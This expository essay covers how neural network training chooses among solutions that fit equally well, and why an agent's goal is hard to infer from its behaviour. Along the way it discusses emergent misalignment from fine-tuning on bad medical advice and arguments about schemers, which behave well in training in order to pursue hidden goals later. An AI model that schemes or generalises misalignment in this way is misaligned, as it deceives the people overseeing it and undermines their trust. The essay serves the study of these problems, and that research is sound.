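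Ordinary experience with neural networks supports this reply. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function can fit those 992 perfectly and still give any of 19,999 answers to each remaining problem. Almost all such functions get nearly all the remaining problems wrong, yet the trained network could solve new ones.

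The network's design allows functions that fit the training data but fail on other examples. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples. These "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on the held-out examples, where guessing would score 50% and an ordinary network scored 98.5%. Their weights were often close to those that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training avoids a great many bad solutions that it could reach.

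Held-out examples usually come from the training distribution, so they can't distinguish a network that seeks doors from one that seeks red things. Fine-tuned language models provide a closer test.

### Bad advice about medicine, or about everything

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one narrow domain can make it behave badly in many others, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions. Both "give bad medical advice" and "be bad in general" fit the data, and training produced the second.

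The researchers then forced the model to learn the narrow rule by penalising the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on questions outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The narrow solution therefore exists, and it produces the behaviour shown in the training data as well as the general solution does.

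To find out why ordinary training avoids the narrow solution, they compared it with the general solution in three forms: a single steering vector and two kinds of LoRA adapter, which are pairs of small matrices whose product changes a layer's weights. They rescaled each solution to a range of sizes and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution usually needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's. Its loss also rose faster when they added random noise at right angles to the learned weights.

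Comparing adapter norms needs some care, because multiplying one of an adapter's matrices by 3 and dividing the other by 3 changes their sizes but not the function. The steering vector has no such pair of matrices, and it gave the same result.

In the last test, the researchers started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model went back to being generally misaligned. This is strong evidence that training favors the general solution over the narrow one, although the general solution also had a somewhat lower training loss.

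The general model fits the medical data better, even though its bad answers to non-medical questions are irrelevant to that data. In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers suggests that this is because the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and occasional mistakes raise the loss sharply. If the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.8, its average loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the narrow model gives it 0.95 on 95% of questions but only 0.01 on the 5% that it misclassifies as non-medical, its average probability is higher, at about 0.90, but so is its average loss, at 0.28. The researchers hadn't yet tested this explanation.

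The preference also persisted despite some attempts to change it. When good advice from other domains was mixed into the training data, the model still became generally misaligned with only a sixth of the data being bad advice. With less bad advice, it didn't learn either rule well. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one combination of model and data, and none improved general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. But researchers disagree about how well harmless data prevents the problem. According to *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), much of the disagreement comes from the standard test, whose results change substantially when the prompts are longer.

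Turner, Soligo and colleagues found one other way to produce a narrow model, by training the smallest adapter repeatedly on about four examples. The resulting model gave bad medical advice much less often, and in some cases all its misaligned answers were in Mandarin.

So the reply is partly right about this case, because training reliably produced the same solution. Someone who had seen these experiments could predict what the next model would do. But that solution was the more dangerous one, and it surprised the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment.

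### Predicting how one value affects others

A more useful prediction would come before training and cover many traits. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how it wants its Claude models to behave. They used two methods to train four base models on one value at a time, and measured how training on each of 49 values affected all 66.

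The test consisted of 11,188 situations in which two values recommend different actions. A second language model scored how well each action followed a value. If a model followed some value 60% of the time before training on another and 80% afterwards, the effect is

$$\frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6}=0.5,$$

because training closed half the remaining gap. When a value loses ground, the researchers divide the drop by the original score instead.

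To predict these effects, they had each base model write responses that supported a value and responses that opposed it. The difference in average internal activity between the two sets gives a direction for that value. If two values have similar directions, training on one should strengthen the other. The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for comparing written descriptions of the values. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because each pair of values has a single similarity score, even when training on the first affects the second differently than the reverse.

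If the scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means that the method would order two randomly chosen effects correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 85% for a method at the ceiling. This is progress on predicting a network's behaviour, and unlike Brown and Young's model of maze agents, the method doesn't require watching similar agents after training. It also seems to reflect something that models share, since the tables of similarities between values had an average correlation of 0.84 across models. But it leaves most of the variation unexplained, and an average shift between two values is weak evidence of which of two rival goals a particular run has learned.

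### Loss and complexity

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed, makes the idea of a preference between solutions precise for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over weight settings, and after seeing data it multiplies each setting's probability by how likely that setting makes the data. The weight it gives to a region U after n examples is

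$$Z_n(U)=\int_U e^{-nL(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where φ is the prior and L is the average loss. For large n, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the approximation

$$-\ln Z_n(U)\approx nL(u)+\lambda\ln n,$$

where u is the best setting in the region. The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. The learner prefers the region where the total is smaller.

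λ describes how quickly the set of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard rises. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With a loss of a² + b², the settings within ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. With a loss of (a + b − 3)², like that of the two rival scorers when x₁ always equals x₂, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε. There λ is only ½, because the weights can move along the strip for free.

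The λ ln n term follows from this. After n examples, the learner has nearly ruled out settings with an excess loss much above 1/n. The remaining volume is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ ln n.

In simple cases, λ is half the number of weights that affect the loss. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) write this as ½(N − N_free), where N is the number of weights and N_free is the number of independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss. The formula can fail when the set of weight settings that minimize the loss crosses itself, as it does for a loss of a²b².

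Suppose recognising a door takes four more effective weights than recognising red, so the λ gap is 2. If both solutions have the same loss, the odds in favour of red are n² to 1. The table gives these odds, along with the odds if the simpler solution, red, has a loss 0.01 higher. Both calculations leave out smaller terms.

| Examples | Odds for the simpler solution, equal loss | Odds if its loss is 0.01 higher |
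|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40,000 to 1 | 5,400 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 3,000 | 9,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,200,000 |

In the middle column, more of the same data only strengthens the preference for red, whether or not red was the intended goal. In the last column, the preference reverses at about 1,460 examples. A loss gap of 0.01 could arise if one maze in a thousand has a blue door and the red-seeking network's loss is 10 higher on that maze. Adding more mazes with red doors would not produce this reversal.

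Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that, before the reversal, a learner with too few examples may settle on a simpler approximation even when the intended behaviour is the single best fit to the data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that nothing in the theory implies that the selected solution is the intended one.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues' results are consistent with this account, since the general solution had the lower loss and tolerated more noise. But adding noise of a fixed size measures the width of the low-loss region around a solution at only one scale, while λ describes how the region's volume shrinks as the permitted loss approaches the minimum.

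### Whether exact symmetries change the odds

An exact symmetry doesn't change a network's function, but it could affect which function training selects by giving some functions more weight settings than others. Reordering the units usually has no such effect. If two functions each use every unit of a hidden layer, and no two units are identical, both have the same number of equivalent orderings. As long as the prior treats all units alike, this number multiplies both sides of the odds and cancels. The sign flips of tanh units also cancel, as do the rescalings of active ReLU units if both functions use the same number of them.

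Spare units do lower λ. For example, a network with two inputs, two tanh units and one output has nine weights, counting the biases. A function that needs both units has a λ of 4.5, provided that changing any of its weights affects the training loss. If a function needs only one unit, the other unit's outgoing weight can be zero. The spare unit's two incoming weights and its bias can then take any values, so λ falls to ½(9 − 3) = 3.

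If both functions fit equally well, the odds in favour of the simpler one are n^1.5 to 1, or about 32,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples. Duplicated units also add free directions. Duplication reduces the number of distinct orderings, but only by a fixed factor, which matters less as n grows.

This complicates the claim under test because, although rewriting a finished network can't change its goal, the number of ways to rewrite each candidate can affect which one a Bayesian learner ends up with.

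λ also counts directions that are free only on the training data. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same training examples, as the two units of the rival scorers do. A low λ can therefore mean that one function has many descriptions, or that many functions fit the data.

The rival scorers' weights, (2, 1) and (1, 2), lie on the same line of perfect fits, so λ doesn't distinguish them, and the choice depends on the prior or the details of training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that weight decay tends to remove weight in directions where the training activity doesn't vary. For the scorers, that means removing the difference between the outgoing weights, which leaves (1.5, 1.5). If x₁ stood for "door" and x₂ for "red", this network would value a blue door as much as a red object that isn't a door, which is predictable but probably not what anybody wanted.

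One can also estimate volumes directly, without taking the limit that defines λ. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) does this for neighbourhoods of weights that behave almost identically. For a trained language model with 31 million weights, it estimates the probability that random initial weights land in the model's neighbourhood at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

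Comparing networks is more informative. A poisoned image classifier had a smaller volume than an ordinary one, even when the researchers measured both on training images where they behaved the same. This is promising for detecting bad generalisation without knowing which inputs would reveal it. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, and nobody knows how close these estimates are to the true volumes.

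### What to count

More controversial arguments rely on counting goals instead of weights. One concerns schemers, AI systems that behave well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. Carlsmith, whom Belrose and Pope quote, argues that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific one. By this argument, there are "more" schemers, so other things equal, we should expect training to select one.

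Belrose and Pope reply that, by the same reasoning, the addition network would fail on new problems. They blame the principle of indifference, which gives every outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. They also think goals are the wrong thing to count, because a goal only summarises behaviour, and training acts on the behaviour.

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a later essay, takes the middle position that counting provides some evidence about AI systems, but less the further the counting is from how training works. It illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it depends on how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if one picks two random points on the circle, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks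 a random midpoint inside the circle.

A commenter proposes counting the possible weight settings of an enormous transformer, and expects only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent ones to be friendly. The author finds this a more reasonable starting point but doubts the conclusion. For comparison, a selection process can reliably produce legs, even though very few of the possible genomes for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs.

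The addition example is a good objection to counting all functions equally, but a much weaker one to counting weight settings, since simple functions may correspond to more settings. Belrose's later work with Scherlis supports an explanation of this kind. The example doesn't refute Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result, which doesn't depend on counting.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

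Volumes predict what training selects only if gradient descent favours large volumes. Levine stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and that its link to gradient descent is still open. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably doesn't sample weights from the Bayesian posterior, the learner's distribution over weights after seeing the data. They find a weaker claim reasonable, that the chance of ending up in a low-loss region is proportional to the prior probability of the whole basin around it.

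Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stages of training as diffusion through a porous material. Assuming large batches of examples, they derive that the distribution of the weights settles locally into a tempered version of the posterior that also depends on how accessible different regions are. Tempering changes how much each example counts. If each example counted a tenth as much as usual, 1,000 examples would count as 100, and a λ gap of 2 would give odds of 10,000 to 1 instead of a million to 1. A solution that training can't reach from its starting point may not appear, however large its volume.

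Some experimental results resemble the Bayesian account. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe work by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. A Bayesian learner can make the same switch as it sees more data.

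Other results fit less well. At odds of a million to 1, almost every random seed should lead to the same solution, yet the small transformers that turned statements into questions split between two rules. Either the rules had similar values of λ or the seed affected which solution a run could reach. A Bayesian learner would also respond quickly to distinguishing examples, since a single one with an extra loss of 10 divides the odds by about 22,000. But agents in the corner maze kept going to the corner until roughly a tenth of their levels were distinguishing. They learned from rewards, though, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly.

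Levine poses the coin problem in its simplest form. A two-layer network learns by imitation to play a one-dimensional CoinRun, with the coin placed randomly in some share of the training episodes. Levine asks how likely the trained network is to move right when the coin is to its left, given that share. For linear policies, the answer provably depends on how the input encodes the positions, not on the initial weights. As of September 2026, the question was open for networks of finite width, even with two hidden units and the coin always at the end during training.

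## Reward functions that the same behaviour fits

Suppose training has finished and an observer knows the network's output for every possible input, including mazes unlike those in training. Exact weight symmetries don't change these outputs, so neither they nor off-distribution divergence leaves any uncertainty about the network's behaviour. Its goal can still be ambiguous, because many reward functions would lead an agent to make exactly the same choices.

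A reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step from a state s to a state s′ by an action a. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring R from behaviour.

### Potential shaping

A programmer can change an agent's rewards a great deal without changing its best policy, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number, and replace R with

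$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over n steps, the added terms come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Potential shaping therefore lowers the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and the best path is still the best. The argument doesn't depend on where each action leads, so it works in any environment with the same discount. (If the task can end, Φ has to be zero in the final state.)

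For example, suppose an agent is either at a door or away from it, and at each step it can stay or move. It earns a reward of 1 for every step that ends at the door. Let γ be ½, and let Φ be 4 at the door and 0 away from it.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 0 | 0 |
| Move to the door | 1 | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 |
| Stay at the door | 1 | 1 + 2 − 4 = −1 |
| Move away from the door | 0 | 0 + 0 − 4 = −4 |

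From the door, staying forever returns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 with the original reward and −2 with the shaped one. Leaving for good returns 0 and −4 respectively, so staying is better by 2 in both cases. From the other state, going to the door and staying there returns 2 with either reward, and never going returns 0. Both rewards therefore produce an agent that goes to the door and stays. But someone reading the shaped rewards might think the agent dislikes being at the door, since the reward is −1 for every step there and 0 for every step away.

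Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged, because it multiplies every difference between returns by that number. Ng and colleagues prove that any other change can make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of an added reward that changes which behaviour is best. A cyclist loses 1 for each move and earns 100 for reaching a goal, with no discounting. If a programmer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm's learning agent similarly rode in circles around its starting point in 1998. Making the added reward equal to the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each move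 forward prevents this, because the agent loses the 3 again when it moves back.

### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sort reward functions into groups by what they produce. Let f(R) be what the observer sees, such as the agent's choices in one environment. Two rewards are in the same group if f gives the same result for both, and no amount of that kind of data can separate them. This is partial identifiability: the data determine the group but not the member. Now let g(R) be whatever the observer wants to work out, such as the best policy in another environment. The ambiguity is harmless if

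$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\ \Longrightarrow\ g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

The size of the groups depends on how the agent chooses. An agent that always takes the best action reveals little about how much worse the others are. In the door example, a reward of −100 for each step that ends away from the door would fit its behaviour as well as a reward of 0. A noisy agent reveals more if it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Suppose it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the best expected return after that action and β is a known number. Skalse and colleagues prove that its choices determine the reward up to potential shaping and one other change, which they call S′-redistribution. The rewards can no longer be scaled without changing the behaviour, because doubling them would make the agent less noisy.

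S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. Suppose an agent at a fork can wait, which earns 1, or enter a tunnel that leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. The episode then ends. Two rewards for the rooms give these results:

| | Red room | Blue room | Tunnel's expected reward at 50% red | Tunnel's expected reward at 90% red |
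|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Second reward | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

At even odds, the tunnel is worth 2 under both rewards, so the agent behaves the same with either. If the tunnel starts leading to the red room 90% of the time, the agent should enter under the first reward and wait under the second. The difference in the tunnel's value can be made arbitrarily large. For example, with −13 for red and 17 for blue, the tunnel is still worth 2 at even odds but −10 at 90% red. Skalse and colleagues prove that such rewards can be constructed for any action whose outcome probabilities change.

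They point out that redistribution disappears if the reward can't depend on the next state. The problem in the tunnel remains, however. If the agent gets its reward of 4 one step later, for being in the room, the reward depends only on the current state, but the two reward functions still agree at even odds and disagree at 90%.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, for given dynamics and a given discount, exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. An observer who has narrowed a noisy agent's reward down to such a group can therefore use any reward in the group in the same environment. If the dynamics change, shaping and scaling still preserve the ranking, but redistribution may not. If the discount changes, even shaping can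 alter the ranking. With a discount of 0.9 in the door example, the original reward gives 10 for staying at the door forever and 0 for leaving. The shaped reward gives −10 for staying and −4 for leaving, so an agent that maximised it would leave.

None of this changes what a network with fixed weights does. If it can't observe the tunnel's odds, it enters just as often after they change. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour in an agent that adapts to the new odds, perhaps through further training, or in a new agent built to maximise the inferred reward.

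If a sign at the fork shows the odds, the network's function includes its response to every possible sign. Suppose β is 1. At even odds, the agent enters the tunnel 73% of the time with either reward. When the sign shows 90% red, it enters 93% of the time with the first reward and 35% with the second, so the observer can tell which reward fits.

This is the idea behind testing an agent in several environments. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to resolve the ambiguity. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then chooses whichever should add most to what the observer knows. In their experiments, it learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth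 of the demonstrations that other methods needed. But it assumes that the agent is optimal apart from noise of a known strength. If that assumption is wrong, the guarantees include an extra error proportional to how far the agent falls short of optimal.

### An agent that pursues the opposite goal badly

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans can mistake a flaw in its planning for a preference. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits the step after that have a reward of 30. This person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and it fits human behaviour better than the usual exponential discounting.

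At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, compared with 0 for going home. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who didn't foresee this change of mind would buy a membership and never use it. An observer who assumed consistent planning might conclude that the person likes owning memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that when an agent discounts non-exponentially, an observer generally can't learn enough about its reward from its behaviour to work out which policy would be best for it.

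Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that every reward fits every behaviour unless we make assumptions about how the agent plans. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p is a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy p(R). Any reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and outputs the observed policy.

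One of the pairs that fit is the exact opposite of the obvious one. Define a planner −p that treats every reward as p would treat its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R).$$

Two explanations of the scoring network's behaviour predict the same choice for every pair of options. The obvious one is that its goal is a high score and it picks the option that scores highest. The other is that its goal is a low score, but it is so bad at achieving this that it always picks the option that scores highest.

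More environments don't help, because an agent with every reward negated that favours low reward instead of high would behave the same way in all of them. At the fork, an agent that assigned −4 to the red room, 0 to the blue room and −1 to waiting, and favoured the lowest expected reward, would match the first agent's percentages for every sign. Villin and colleagues exclude this agent only by assuming that the expert tries to maximise its reward. Training doesn't exclude it either, because training rewards behaviour and both agents behave the same way.

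Choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably distinguish a pair from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The opposite pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its program is about as long as the original's. It might even be shorter in a programming language whose basic search operation finds the lowest value.

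Some strange pairs are simpler still. Any pair that fits the agent's behaviour contains enough information to compute it. A few more lines of code can turn the computed behaviour into a pair in which the agent has no goal and simply acts this way, or one in which it earns 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. These strange pairs are therefore always close to the simplest possible.

An explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to describe when and how the agent makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a human planner would have to include such details. This argument is informal because nobody has precisely defined a reasonable explanation.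 But the opposite pair is enough to prevent simplicity from reliably identifying the goal, even without this argument.

### Ruling out the strange explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves reply that people need normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or a roughly rational choice, which observation alone can't supply. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions.

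A few modest requirements narrow the candidate reward functions considerably. Requiring goals to concern outcomes, as earlier definitions did to exclude the bottle cap, rules out the agent that is rewarded for whatever it does. Requiring that a different reward would have changed the agent's behaviour rules out the agent that wants nothing. Requiring rough competence rules out the agent that always gets the opposite of what it wants.

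These assumptions do not settle the gym case, because a person who plans inconsistently and a person who likes owning memberships are both roughly competent. Offering a membership that commits its members to exercising could help distinguish them. The inconsistent planner would accept at the start, while someone who liked owning a card but hated exercise might refuse. Once assumptions have limited the possible planners, observing behaviour in more environments can separate the explanations.

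Even rough assumptions can be useful. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve route quality by 16–24%. This improvement is stronger evidence that the assumptions are useful than that the inferred preferences are what travellers really want. Skalse and Abate warn that no realistic model of human choice will be completely accurate, and describe an experiment by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model led to large errors in the inferred reward.

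Researchers can also look at how a network computes its choices, which could distinguish a network that looks up a stored move for every maze from one that finds the goal object and works out a route. Editing the channels that marked the cheese's position changed the maze agent's moves, which is evidence that it used that position. At the fork, a researcher might find separate representations of the red and blue rooms' values, even if the network's choices never revealed them.

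Internal evidence helps much less with the opposite pair. Suppose a tanh unit in the network is high for good options and later layers favour high values. The sign-flip symmetry turns this into a network whose unit is low for those options and whose later layers favour low values. Someone could describe the first network as seeking good things and the second as failing to seek bad ones, although they differ only by a change of coordinates. To decide what the unit's sign means, a researcher needs something else, such as the assumption that the network is competent.

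### Whether a goal can go beyond behaviour

One view is that two goals are the same if they never lead to different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a behavioural approach on which people are justified in attributing intentions to a system when this helps to explain and predict what it does. Two rewards that differ by shaping lead to the same best policies under any dynamics, so on this view, treating them as different goals would be like treating Celsius and Fahrenheit readings as different temperatures. Similarly, if an agent always gets the highest score available, it would be needlessly complicated to describe it as wanting a low score rather than a high one.

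The other view is that the internal cause of behaviour is a fact beyond the behaviour itself. Economists make a similar distinction between summarising what people do and inferring the preferences behind it. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had a very high tax on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, past behaviour gave little direct evidence of how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated car owners' preferences, and predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most people, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

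A defender of the first view can accept much of this, because how people would respond to a new tax is also behaviour. The historical data don't include it, but a complete account of what people would do in every situation would. The prediction that most people would benefit is harder to reconcile with that view, because if people's preferences and planning were both reversed, they would buy exactly the same cars, but the same policy would make them worse off.

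The difference between R and −R matters to anyone who wants to help an agent get what it wants, because a helper who maximised the wrong one would do the worst possible thing by the agent's own standard. Skalse and Abate (2024) likewise say that inferring someone's true preferences is essential for learning what they want, but not for imitating them. This is a good reason to care about more than behaviour when the agent is a person, whose welfare matters independently of anyone's predictions. It is less clear that a maze network can get what it wants in any sense apart from what it does.

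Changing a network's internals can also expose differences that no input reveals. Two networks at the fork without a sign could each store the tunnel's odds separately from the value of each room. The first might store 4 for red and 0 for blue, and the second the reverse. At even odds, they compute the same function, so they belong to the same fibre if they share an architecture. But if someone changes the stored odds to 90% red in both, the first still favours the tunnel and the second starts to favour waiting.

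People who think goals go beyond behaviour can say that the networks had different goals all along. Those who disagree can say that the edit created two new networks with different goals, or they can widen "behaviour" to include responses to edits and further training. Both sides would make the same predictions about these networks, but they differ on whether the stored values were already part of each network's goal before they affected anything the network could do.
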